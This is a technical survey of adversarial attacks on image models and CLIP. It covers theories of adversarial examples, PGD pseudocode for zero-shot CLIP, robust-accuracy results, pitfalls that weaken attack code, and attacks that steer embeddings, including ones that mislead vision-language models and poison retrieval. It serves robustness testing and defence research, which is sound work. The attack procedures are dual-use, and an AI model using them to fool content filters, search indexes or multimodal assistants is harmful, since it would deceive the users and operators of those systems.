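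Improving the loss strengthened the attack more than improving the step size did. Across 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best standard version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with the DLR loss.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Its settings are public and fixed, so a designer can, knowingly or not, build a defence that defeats its four attacks and no others. A low AutoAttack score refutes a claim of robustness, but a defence with a high score still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

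### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. The pockets would be too rare to turn up in a test set, yet almost every image would have one nearby.

Goodfellow and colleagues objected that such pockets cannot explain transfer, since there is no reason for two irregular networks to have them in the same places. In their linear account, the direction of the perturbation matters rather than the exact point it reaches. When they moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the label became wrong and stayed wrong over a wide range of distances. Different networks learn similar weights from similar data, so a harmful direction for one is often harmful for another. They tested this with adversarial examples made for a maxout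 network. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, a deliberately non-linear model, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity does not explain every mistake.

Adversarial training is difficult to explain with the linear account alone. Mądry and colleagues built their robust networks from the same nearly linear components as other networks, yet theirs resisted attacks much better. They also found adversarial perturbations that point away from the original gradient, which a purely linear model would not have. Linear behaviour explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it explains less well why ordinary training produces networks that are sensitive to those changes.

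*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the explanation lies in the data. Images contain "non-robust features", patterns people don't notice that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. For two classes with labels y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is any function h that turns an image into a number. It is useful if the average of y·h(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst δ within the budget for each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

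In the key experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019), the researchers chose a new label at random for each photograph in a training set and perturbed the image until an ordinary classifier gave it that label. For example, they might alter a photograph of a cat until the classifier called it a dog. They put the altered images in a new training set under the new labels, most of which looked wrong to a person. They then trained a fresh network on this set only and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing about real dogs. But it labelled the unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that real dogs have too.

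The result offers another explanation for transfer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis of the debate, presents the argument that other networks learn the same features because these are reliably present in real images. It also describes an experiment that makes human and machine perception seem less distinct. People who had to guess which label a computer would give to an adversarial image did better than chance on most of the images.

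Preetum Nakkiran (2019) replied to Ilyas and colleagues in the online journal *Distill* with "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too". He constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one network. They barely transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns next to nothing about ordinary images. His result is consistent with the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples can come from useful features, but it shows that not all of them do. The kind of example an attack finds therefore depends partly on the attack, and only examples based on features that networks share should be expected to transfer.

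*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another possible cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so a change meant for one feature also disturbs others.

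## Attacking CLIP as a classifier

With fixed class prompts, CLIP returns one score per class, like any other image classifier. Each score has a gradient with respect to every pixel value, so PGD can be applied to CLIP directly.

### The procedure

An untargeted PGD attack on zero-shot CLIP looks like this:

```
input: image x with values in [0, 1], correct class y, prompts for K classes,
       budget ε, step size α, number of steps N
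for each class k:
    t_k = text encoder(prompt k), scaled to length 1
z = x + uniform random noise in [−ε, ε], separately for each value
z = clip z to [0, 1]
repeat N times:
    u = image encoder(normalise(z)), scaled to length 1
    s_k = 100 · (u · t_k), for every class k
    L = −log( exp(s_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k) )
    g = gradient of L with respect to z
    z = z + α · sign(g)
    z = clip z to [x − ε, x + ε]
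    z = clip z to [0, 1]
return z
```

"Normalise" is the part of CLIP's preprocessing that rescales the colour channels. It belongs inside the loop so that ε and α apply to the ordinary colour values. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the image encoder.

The first part of the backward pass has a simple form. With p_k for the probability that CLIP gives to class k, the gradient with respect to the scaled image embedding u is

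∂L/∂u = 100 · (Σ_k p_k t_k − t_y).

Each step therefore pushes the embedding away from the correct description and towards an average of all the descriptions, weighted by their current probabilities. For the earlier dog photograph, with probabilities of 99.2%, 0.7% and 0.1%, the weights in the bracket are −0.0076 for "dog", +0.0067 for "cat" and +0.0009 for "fox". The attack moves the embedding mostly towards "cat", the second most probable description, even though the attack has no chosen target. The rest of the backward pass determines whether to raise or lower each pixel value to produce this push.

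A targeted attack replaces y with the target class and subtracts the step, as with FGSM, so the image embedding moves towards the embedding of the target's description.

### Fort's experiments of January 2021

The first attacks followed within days of CLIP's release. In a blog post of 12 January 2021, *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Stanislav Fort tried a targeted attack on CIFAR-10. He used the ten bare class names ("airplane", "frog", "deer" and so on) as prompts, and CLIP labelled 87.37% of the unaltered test images correctly.

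Fort then picked a wrong label for an image, computed the cross-entropy for that label and changed the pixels by gradient descent until CLIP gave the label as high a probability as he wanted. He chose a learning rate of 0.1 "at random". Fewer than 100 steps typically gave the wrong class a probability above 90%.

The post demonstrates the attack more than it measures it. It reports that the altered pictures look similar to the originals and that changing one class to another was generally very easy, but it gives no perturbation budget and no accuracy under attack to compare with the 87.37%.

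In the more original part of the post, Fort tests whether adversarial examples still work when the labels are reworded. He made examples against one list of labels and then classified them with a list of synonyms, such as "kitty" for "cat" and "hound" for "dog". A picture of an airplane altered to pass as "frog" came out as "toad" on the second list. He then tried longer descriptions. An airplane altered to pass as "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", while the unaltered picture matched "vehicle that flies in the air". He reports that the examples still carried over to descriptions this vague, but to a much lower extent.

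Fort concluded that the altered image really looks like the target class to CLIP, and that the effect is not specific to one label. The examples support the second conclusion well, since a perturbation that worked only against the string "frog" would not have produced "toad". The first conclusion needs more evidence, because training has placed the text embeddings of "frog" and "toad" close together. Suppose their cosine is 0.9. A change that moves the image embedding straight towards "frog", raising its cosine with "frog" by 0.10, also raises its cosine with "toad" by about 0.09, even if the perturbation contains nothing that resembles a frog. Ilyas and colleagues disagreed with Nakkiran about whether perturbations contain patterns that resemble the target class, and answering that question takes a second, separately trained network.

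The post also shows individual pictures but gives no success rates. With ten labels, an altered image assigned a wrong label at random would get the matching one about one time in nine. Running the test on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and counting the matches would show how much better the attack does than chance. Until then, the safe conclusion is that an attacker who doesn't know the user's exact prompts may well succeed by guessing a synonym.

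### Robust accuracy of undefended encoders

Nearly two years later, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) established a standard way to measure CLIP's robustness to attack in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. Users value CLIP because it works on tasks it wasn't trained for, so the researchers asked whether robustness can carry over to such tasks too. They used a small dataset to train CLIP to resist attacks, then tested it on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Its average robust accuracy was more than 31 points higher than the original CLIP's. Most later papers also report an average over a dozen or so datasets, and in doing so show how the unmodified model performs on each.

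Schlarmann and colleagues attacked ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model in common use, at ε = 2/255. They used two of the attacks from AutoAttack, APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 iterations each. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.9% to 0.0%, and average accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0%. Only on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, did accuracy stay above 0.0%, at 0.1%, and it fell to 0.0% at ε = 4/255.

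One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, consists of microscope images of tissue in two classes. CLIP labels 52.0% of them correctly without an attack, barely more than the 50% expected from random guessing, and 0.0% under attack. Robust accuracy can fall below the level of guessing because the attacker knows the correct label and alters the image to steer CLIP away from it.

The smaller ViT-B/32 gives the same picture. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, attacked it with ten steps of PGD.

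| Encoder | Test images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 2/255 | 74.9% | 0.0% | Schlarmann and colleagues |
| ViT-L/14 | 13 other datasets | 2/255 | 73.1% | 0.0% | Schlarmann and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 2/255 | 62.2% | 0.0% | Schlarmann and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | 13 other datasets | 2/255 | 64.1% | 0.0% | Schlarmann and colleagues |
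| ViT-B/32 | 13 datasets, a different selection | 4/255 | 62.57% | 0.11% | Su and Balogh |

The fifth row has the highest robust accuracy in the table, 0.11%, even though its budget is twice as large as in the rows above it. This remaining accuracy probably reflects adversarial examples that the ten-step attack missed, not resistance.

There is less evidence on CLIP's successors, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested two large OpenCLIP encoders, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, with the same pair of APGD attacks at 2/255. Only the versions whose image encoder they had adversarially fine-tuned resisted attacks on images.

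*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) compares six encoders, including SigLIP, on a new score called ITE. Four adversarially trained encoders scored between 3.3 and 5.0 at the largest budget. SigLIP scored between 0.08 and 0.35 at every budget, about the same as ordinary, undefended CLIP. ITE does not measure robust accuracy or how often an attack would succeed. According to the paper, the comparison also can't isolate a cause, because SigLIP differs from the CLIP models in its loss, size and training.

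Anyone who wants the missing figure can run the procedure above on SigLIP with little change. SigLIP multiplies the cosine by its own learned factor and adds the same constant to every class's score. The constant does not change the softmax, so the cross-entropy attack works as before.

More training data doesn't seem to help much either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP-type encoders of ViT-L/14 size that differ in their training data. MetaCLIP, an open attempt to rebuild CLIP's data collection, has one version trained on 400 million pairs and another trained on far more. The larger collection brought minimal benefits, and the smaller version did better under two kinds of mask that cover parts of the picture. Masking is a different test from a 2/255 perturbation, so this result is only indirect evidence about robustness to such perturbations.

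### Choices that change the result

Almost any competent version of the attack brings undefended CLIP's accuracy close to 0%, which makes the original model useful for checking attack code. If it keeps more than a percent or so of its accuracy at 2/255, the code is more likely to be wrong than the published results. Schlarmann and colleagues applied the same principle to large vision-language models, designing their series of attacks to break the original models completely. The attack's settings matter more when an encoder has some resistance, because a weak attack will make it look more resistant than it is.

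**Loss and target.** Attacks usually use untargeted cross-entropy. Mao and colleagues also used the untargeted DLR loss, which Schlarmann and colleagues call weaker than the targeted version they used instead. Tests with the same name don't always include the same attacks. For example, *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports "AutoAttack" results from two APGD attacks, without FAB or Square Attack.

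Untargeted attacks can also help a defence find the correct label. Su and Balogh built a defence that flips and rotates the picture, measures how the embedding moves and uses that movement to correct the embedding. With the correction, CLIP labelled 91.80% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 79.39% of the unaltered ones. The gradient formula suggests this may happen because an untargeted attack pushes the embedding directly away from the correct description, so the direction of the push reveals the correct label. Su and Balogh call this a fundamental flaw of untargeted gradient attacks, and they also tested attacks that limit or remove it. A tester who uses only untargeted attacks could badly overrate a defence of this kind.

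**Temperature.** Leaving out the factor of 100 changes the direction of the gradient as well as its size, so it affects PGD even though PGD uses only the gradient's sign. In the dog example, with the factor included, 88% of the push towards wrong descriptions goes to "cat" and 12% to "fox". Without it, the three probabilities are nearly equal, and the split is 50.5% to 49.5%. With 1,000 classes and no factor, each wrong description would get about 0.1% of the push, however far it is from the image. The attack then moves the embedding towards the average of all descriptions, although it only needs to bring it closer to one wrong description than to the correct one. Undefended CLIP will probably be fooled anyway, but an encoder with some resistance could appear more robust than it is.

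A tester can build each class vector from one prompt template, such as "a photo of a dog", or from many. OpenAI's method for ImageNet encodes 80 templates per class and averages the embeddings. The attack takes the same compute either way, because each class still ends up with one vector. The attack and the final classification need to use the same vectors. If the tester attacks a single template and then scores the images with the average of 80, the test measures transfer between prompts, and the model will tend to look more robust than it is.

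Better prompts don't protect CLIP from attack. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) used an automatic search to choose the wording of the prompts. Clean ImageNet accuracy for the ResNet50 version rose from 59.85% to 61.78%, but iterative white-box attacks still reduced it to zero. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) varies the wording in the attack instead, making adversarial examples against a whole set of generated descriptions.

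An attack needs more than one step even against undefended CLIP. In tests by Wang and colleagues, single-step FGSM with a large perturbation limit of 8/255 left six CLIP models with between 5.9% and 14.6% accuracy on ImageNet, while 12 smaller steps reduced all six to 0%. The step size also sets a minimum number of steps. With a step size of α = 1/255 and a perturbation limit of ε = 4/255, a pixel value that starts at one edge of its allowed range needs eight steps to reach the other, so a ten-step attack has only two to spare.

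Attack strength varies considerably across published tests. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses a light setting of two steps at 1/255 and a stronger one of ten steps at 2/255, then adds 100-step PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. Harder goals need many more steps. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps to make the vision-language model LLaVA write an exact sentence, and found that 500 were much less successful.

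Extra PGD steps also move the image further past the point where its label changes. Xing and colleagues added weak random noise to pictures and measured how far each embedding moved relative to its length. The embeddings of attacked pictures moved unusually little compared with those of clean ones and became sensitive only to stronger noise, a pattern the researchers call "false stability". An example pushed this far is less fragile than one that stops right at the boundary.

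A random start helps if the gradient at the original image is misleading. On undefended CLIP, repeated runs have almost nothing left to gain. Su and Balogh use a random start, but their printed formula takes the gradient at the original image in every step. Read literally, it would repeat the same step and make PGD no better than FGSM. An implementation based on the formula should take the gradient at the current image instead.

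**Numerical precision.** On a graphics card, OpenAI's code loads CLIP in half precision (16 bits per number). Just below 1, such numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so a probability above roughly 0.9998 rounds to exactly 1. If the softmax also runs in half precision, the gradient of the cross-entropy can then round to zero. With two classes, this happens once the correct description's cosine similarity to the image exceeds the other's by about 0.083, which a clear photograph can easily do. The attack stalls on these images, much as it did with defensive distillation, and the tester counts them as robust. Converting the model to single precision before the attack avoids the problem.

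Schlarmann and colleagues ran the first rounds of their attacks on vision-language models in half precision to save time, then repeated the attack in single precision on the images where those rounds had failed. They describe the single-precision attack as stronger but say it takes more compute.

Saving an adversarial image can also reduce its numerical precision. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes projecting the raw image onto the perturbation budget and the valid colour range, then storing it with 8 bits per value. If ε is a whole number of colour steps, this rounding can't push the image over its budget. It can still undo a very small perturbation, so the final accuracy should be measured on the saved files.

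### Natural changes of style

OpenAI presented CLIP as unusually robust, which seems to conflict with the results above. CLIP is unusually robust to natural distribution shift, where the test pictures differ from the training pictures but nobody has altered them to fool a model. An ImageNet classifier trained on photographs tends to fail on sketches, paintings and objects in odd positions, while CLIP loses much less accuracy on them.

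Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness in one benchmark, with seven natural shifts, three synthetic ones (such as added noise and blur) and 11 adversarial attacks. They compared CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers that use the same type of network. The table gives part of their results. All rows show accuracy in percent except the last, which shows the median size of the perturbation that DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary, needed to change the label, converted here to colour steps.

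| Test | ResNet50, ImageNet | ResNet50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 59.85 | 84.20 | 66.94 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 62.70 | 52.64 | 74.13 | 62.52 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, models) | 35.05 | 60.51 | 50.89 | 77.82 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.20 | 35.46 | 38.10 | 48.47 |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and settings) | 35.77 | 39.82 | 51.12 | 53.45 |
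| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 0.81 | 22.75 | 50.64 | 49.39 |
| Iterative white-box attack, 8/255 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Smallest perturbation, colour steps | 0.51 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.23 |

From ImageNet to sketches, the ordinary ResNet50's accuracy falls by 54 points and the CLIP version's by 24. On paintings and cartoons, CLIP is ahead by at least 25 points with either type of network. The ordinary classifiers stay ahead on ImageNetV2, which was built the same way as ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which largely explains the ordinary ResNet50's accuracy of 0.81% there. CLIP has no advantage over the ordinary ViT-B/16 on that set.

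CLIP's advantage disappears under attack. Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, so a result of 0 means that the true rate is very probably below 0.3%. Every model's accuracy is at or near zero, so the last row is more informative. The perturbation needed to change CLIP's label is a tenth to a quarter of the size needed for the ordinary classifiers. Some of this difference may come from CLIP's lower clean accuracy, because a picture that the model already gets wrong needs no perturbation. But the result doesn't support the idea that CLIP's training has made it harder to attack. CLIP also did worse than the ordinary classifiers on the synthetic shifts, which were noisy and artificially restyled images.

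Wang and colleagues suspect that the natural robustness comes partly from CLIP having been trained on the test pictures or near copies of them. They had no access to OpenAI's training pairs, so they searched YFCC100M, a public collection that supplied some of them. After they removed test images with a close match there, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, one of the synthetic sets. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they used a CLIP encoder to find the matches. Pictures that the encoder places close to common web images may simply be easy to classify, and removing easy pictures lowers accuracy whether or not they were in the training data.

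Robustness to distribution shift is measured as average accuracy on pictures such as sketches that people happened to draw, whereas adversarial robustness depends on the worst picture within a small distance of each test image. A model can therefore label nearly every sketch correctly and still get all of them wrong after a small change to each. Schlarmann and colleagues report that CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 87.9% on ImageNet-R, higher than on ImageNet itself, but 0.0% on the same pictures when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 2/255. CLIP's training data contained many cartoons but no pictures altered to raise its loss.

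Making CLIP more robust to adversarial attacks doesn't guarantee better accuracy on natural images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested ordinary CLIP and an adversarially robust version on hard but unaltered photographs, and the robust version was less accurate on ImageNet-A, at 34.17%. The paper calls such photographs "natural adversarial" images, so a claim that an encoder withstands "adversarial" data may refer to unaltered photographs rather than attacked ones.

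## Attacking CLIP's image embedding without labels

Every attack in the previous section needs the class descriptions, and the untargeted ones also need each image's correct label. An attacker who posts a picture online may have neither. The picture could end up in a search index, a content filter or a chatbot, all of which may use the same encoder. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, point out that practitioners now routinely build systems for classification, segmentation, retrieval and question answering on the same public models. These systems all depend on the encoder's output, so an attacker who can control the embedding doesn't need to know the task.

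### Matching another picture's representation

The idea is older than CLIP. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image x and an unrelated guide image g, and altered the source until a classifier's internal representation of it resembled that of the guide. With φₖ for the output of the network's layer k, they solved

minimise ‖φₖ(z) − φₖ(g)‖₂² subject to ‖z − x‖∞ < ε.

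The formula contains no label. The experiments used a version of L-BFGS that keeps the perturbation within the budget, usually ε = 10/255, and were mostly run on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

For 100 random pairs of photographs, CaffeNet never gave the altered source its original label, and in 95% of cases it gave it the guide's label. On average, the distance to the guide in the second-to-last layer fell to 12% of its starting value. Sabour and colleagues also found that the new representations did not look unusual among those of real photographs. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. Examples made by aiming for a wrong label fitted in much less well.

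The linear account of adversarial examples does not easily explain this result. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, the distance never fell below about 80% of its starting value. The attack also worked almost as well on an untrained network with random orthogonal weights, which suggests that the structure of deep networks is partly responsible. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) extended the method to any target representation, whether or not it comes from a real image.

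### Three objectives

CLIP's embedding is an obvious layer to attack because its users compare embeddings directly. Write u(z) for the embedding of image z and t for that of a text, both scaled to length 1. Within the usual budget around x, the attacker can do one of three things:

- Push the embedding away from the original: maximise ‖u(z) − u(x)‖².
- Pull it towards a chosen image g: minimise ‖u(z) − u(g)‖².
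- Pull it towards a chosen text: minimise ‖u(z) − t‖².

Some papers write these objectives with cosines instead. For vectors a and b of length 1, the two forms are equivalent:

‖a − b‖² = a·a − 2a·b + b·b = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

Minimising the squared distance therefore maximises the cosine. The two gradients differ only by a constant factor, which does not affect PGD because it uses only the gradient's sign. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) prints this identity but calls the left-hand side the Euclidean distance, when it is the squared distance. For example, a cosine of 0.28 gives a squared distance of 1.44 and a distance of 1.2.

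The equivalence fails if the embeddings keep their original lengths, as they do in large vision-language models. An attack could then double an embedding's length, moving it far without changing any cosine. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound on how much a given movement can change a cosine. They state it for one image in two encoders, but the same argument covers a clean and an attacked image in one encoder. If an embedding of length r moves by a distance d, its cosine with any text changes by at most 2d/r. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 1, its cosine with a sentence changes by at most 0.2.

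### Why pushing away needs a random start

The push-away objective has a flaw that can make any encoder look perfectly robust. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixel values. The gradient of the objective is

2 J(z)ᵀ (u(z) − u(x)).

At the unchanged image, z = x and the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero. PGD's step is α times the sign of the gradient, so it is also zero, and the image never changes, however many steps PGD takes. The distance is at its minimum at the original image, so its slope there is zero in every direction, even though a small change in the right direction may move the embedding a long way. FGSM takes its only step from the original image, so it cannot work with this objective.

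PGD's usual random start avoids the zero gradient at the clean image. For small starting noise δ₀, the gradient is roughly 2JᵀJδ₀, where J is the encoder's Jacobian at the clean image. Multiplying by JᵀJ amplifies the noise most in the directions that change the embedding most, so the noise only has to make the first gradient nonzero.

The mistake can go unnoticed in code that uses the cosine. The cosine's gradient at the unchanged image is also zero in theory, but rounding errors may leave tiny values, and the sign function turns each of them into a full step. The attack then starts only because of rounding errors, and it may stop working when someone switches to the squared distance. A tester can check for this by confirming that the distance is above zero after the first step. The two pull objectives don't have this flaw, because the image starts away from its target.

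Researchers have also used this kind of attack to disrupt the embeddings of models other than CLIP. Pulfer and colleagues distort the features of several vision models as much as possible, then measure how much performance drops on a range of tasks and how well the attacks transfer to other models. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) attacks both the embedding and the attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that determines how much each image patch influences the others.

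### The gap between images and texts

Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP and found the images and texts in two completely separate regions of the shared space, with centres 0.82 apart. Each region is also narrow. Pairs of photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 in CLIP's Vision Transformer, and pairs of captions averaged 0.51 in its text encoder, although most of these pairs are unrelated. A photograph and a fitting caption typically have a similarity of only about 0.3.

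How to interpret a cosine similarity therefore depends on whether the target is an image or a text. A cosine of 0.5 with a target image is unremarkable, since two unrelated photographs come close to that without any attack, but 0.5 with a target text is far higher than a real photograph normally reaches. Papers that report only "similarity to the target" can't be compared unless they use the same kind of target.

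The choice of target also depends on how the attacker expects the embedding to be used. Zero-shot classification and text search compare images with texts, so a text target directly raises the similarity score they use. It also requires no picture of the thing described. Search by image compares images with each other, so an image target is more direct. An image target also keeps the embedding in the region where real photographs lie, whereas optimizing strongly towards a text can move it out of that region, which a defender might notice.

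Researchers disagree about the cause of the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the random starting weights, which place the two encoders' outputs in different regions, and to the training loss, which keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains even in a simulation without the previously proposed causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and captions that carry different information from the images.

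### Adversarial Illusions

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test of the text target in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*. They attacked two descendants of CLIP that also handle sound. ImageBind maps several kinds of input into the space of a CLIP Vision Transformer, and AudioCLIP is a further-trained version of CLIP's ResNet-50. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they picked a random wrong label, put it into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" and minimised 1 − cos(u(z), t) with 7,500 steps of PGD. The table shows how often zero-shot classification then gave the chosen label, and the average cosine similarity between the attacked image and the label's description.

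| Input | ImageBind: success | ImageBind: cosine | AudioCLIP: success | AudioCLIP: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct description | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |
| Unaltered, chosen wrong description | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| Attacked, 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| Attacked, 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| Attacked, 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

Pictures altered by a single colour step match a false description about twice as closely as unaltered pictures match their true one. They also receive the false label more often than unaltered pictures receive the right one.

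The same embeddings also misled programs that were not used in the attack. Zhang and colleagues fed embeddings made with a perturbation limit of 16/255 to BindDiffusion, which generates an image from an embedding. A separate classifier gave the attacker's label to 64% of the generated images. It gave the correct label to only 42% of the images that BindDiffusion generated from unaltered photographs. So BindDiffusion still handled the attacked embeddings well, even though a text target pulls them towards the text region. When given the altered photographs themselves, the classifier labelled 77% correctly and gave none the attacker's label.

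In another test, they altered thermal images of streets and pedestrians to bring their embeddings closer to that of the text "A criminal with a gun", then asked the language model PandaGPT to describe them. GPT-4o judged that about two thirds of the answers described something unsafe, compared with none for the unaltered images. The attack also worked on sound recordings, even though ImageBind's training had never paired sound with text. At the second-smallest of five limits on how much the audio could be changed, ImageBind gave the chosen label to 67% of the recordings, and at the next limit to all of them.

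Simple defences helped only until the attack took them into account. JPEG compression reduced the success rate on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but Zhang and colleagues raised it back to 88% by including an approximation of the compression in the attack. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer defence that passes the image through a generative model several times and combines the outcomes, which reduced the success rate on ImageBind to nearly zero. PixelDefend worked in a similar way and an adaptive attack defeated it, so the new result would be more convincing if this defence withstood an attack optimised through the generative model and the repeated sampling.

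### One image for many prompts

The gap also makes another kind of attack possible. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that matches many unrelated descriptions better than real pictures do. For descriptions with embeddings t₁ to tₙ, they maximised the worst match:

maximise over z the smallest of u(z)·t₁, …, u(z)·tₙ.

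An average would be easier to raise, but the image could then fit a few of the descriptions very well and ignore the others.

Such an image can exist because the text embeddings lie close together. If n unit vectors have an average pairwise cosine of c, then for large n their mean has a length of about √c, and its average cosine with the vectors equals that length. Liang and colleagues measured an average pairwise cosine of 0.51 for captions, so the average cosine between a caption and the mean is about 0.71. An image embedding at the centre of the text region would therefore have a cosine with a typical caption more than twice as high as a fitting photograph does. Embeddings of real photographs never reach that region because they lie on the other side of the gap between images and texts.

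Freiberger and colleagues searched for such images in three ways, here with the titles of ten famous paintings as the descriptions:

| Method | Starting point | Access to the model | Cosine with the ten titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no budget | random image | weights | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| PGD, ε = 15/255 | existing picture | weights | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Evolutionary search | random code for an image decoder | scores only | 0.32 to 0.38 |

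The actual paintings score between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. The evolutionary search doesn't need the model's weights, but it tried 558,000 images (31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds). A second experiment used a single image to target 25 random ImageNet classes. The image made with gradient descent scored higher than 99.92% of the real validation photographs of those classes. It also scored higher than 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, which it had not been made for. PGD images also scored higher than real photographs on SigLIP.

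These images differ from the adversarial examples discussed so far. Two of the three methods have no original picture and no budget, and their results need not look like anything to a person. The PGD version does resemble a photograph, but its budget is 15/255 instead of the usual 2/255, and the results were poor at 10/255 or less. The images also pose a different threat, because a single master image placed in a search index can appear at the top for many queries, while an ordinary adversarial example gets one picture mislabelled. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) used 100 queries to make an image that came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries, compared with 102 for the most successful natural image.

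As a defence, Freiberger and colleagues moved the image and text embeddings towards each other by a quarter of the gap between them. The gradient-descent image then outscored only 3.2% of the real photographs, down from 99.92%. A fairer test of the defence is a new image made against the shifted model, and that image still outscored 63.2%.

Shifting the text embeddings by a vector c adds u(z)·c to every score of image z. If c points towards the image region, this adds more to the scores of ordinary photographs than to those of a master image that lies near the texts, so the master image can rank lower in a search. But before any rescaling, the shift adds the same amount to an image's score for every class, so it cannot correct the label of an attacked photograph.

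Chowers, Barzelay and Naparstek (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, report that moving one kind of embedding towards the mean of the other makes many models more robust without any loss of clean accuracy. (According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, two earlier studies found that narrowing the gap after training can hurt performance.) Chowers et al. measure robustness by perturbing the embeddings and counting how often the output changes. In their theory, the gap is at right angles to the embeddings, and the shift then leaves the order of the class scores unchanged, even for images with altered pixels. Their result is therefore not evidence that the shift protects against PGD, which perturbs pixels.

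### Labels or embeddings

The attacks differ in what they require and in what their results measure.

| Attack | Needed besides the image and its encoder | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Label-based, untargeted | correct label, all class descriptions, text encoder | accuracy on that list of classes |
| Push away | nothing | how far the embedding can move |
| Pull towards an image | a target image | how closely one picture can imitate another |
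| Pull towards a text | a target text, text encoder | how closely a picture can match a false description |

A label-based attack is the most efficient way to change a label. The dog photograph from earlier has cosines of 0.27 with "dog" and 0.22 with "cat". If the two descriptions have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, the smallest rotation that brings the image embedding to the boundary between the labels is only 6.4°, which leaves it with a cosine of 0.994 with the original.

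Pulling the embedding straight towards "cat" requires a much larger move, because it also raises the score for "dog". Adding a times the "cat" vector raises the two scores by a and 0.9a, so closing the gap of 0.05 requires a = 0.5. Scaled back to length 1, the embedding has a cosine of 0.59 with "cat" and has turned by 24°. If the budget allows a turn of only 10°, the label-based attack can succeed, but pulling towards "cat" fails. A tester who used only the pull would overestimate how well the encoder resists mislabelling.

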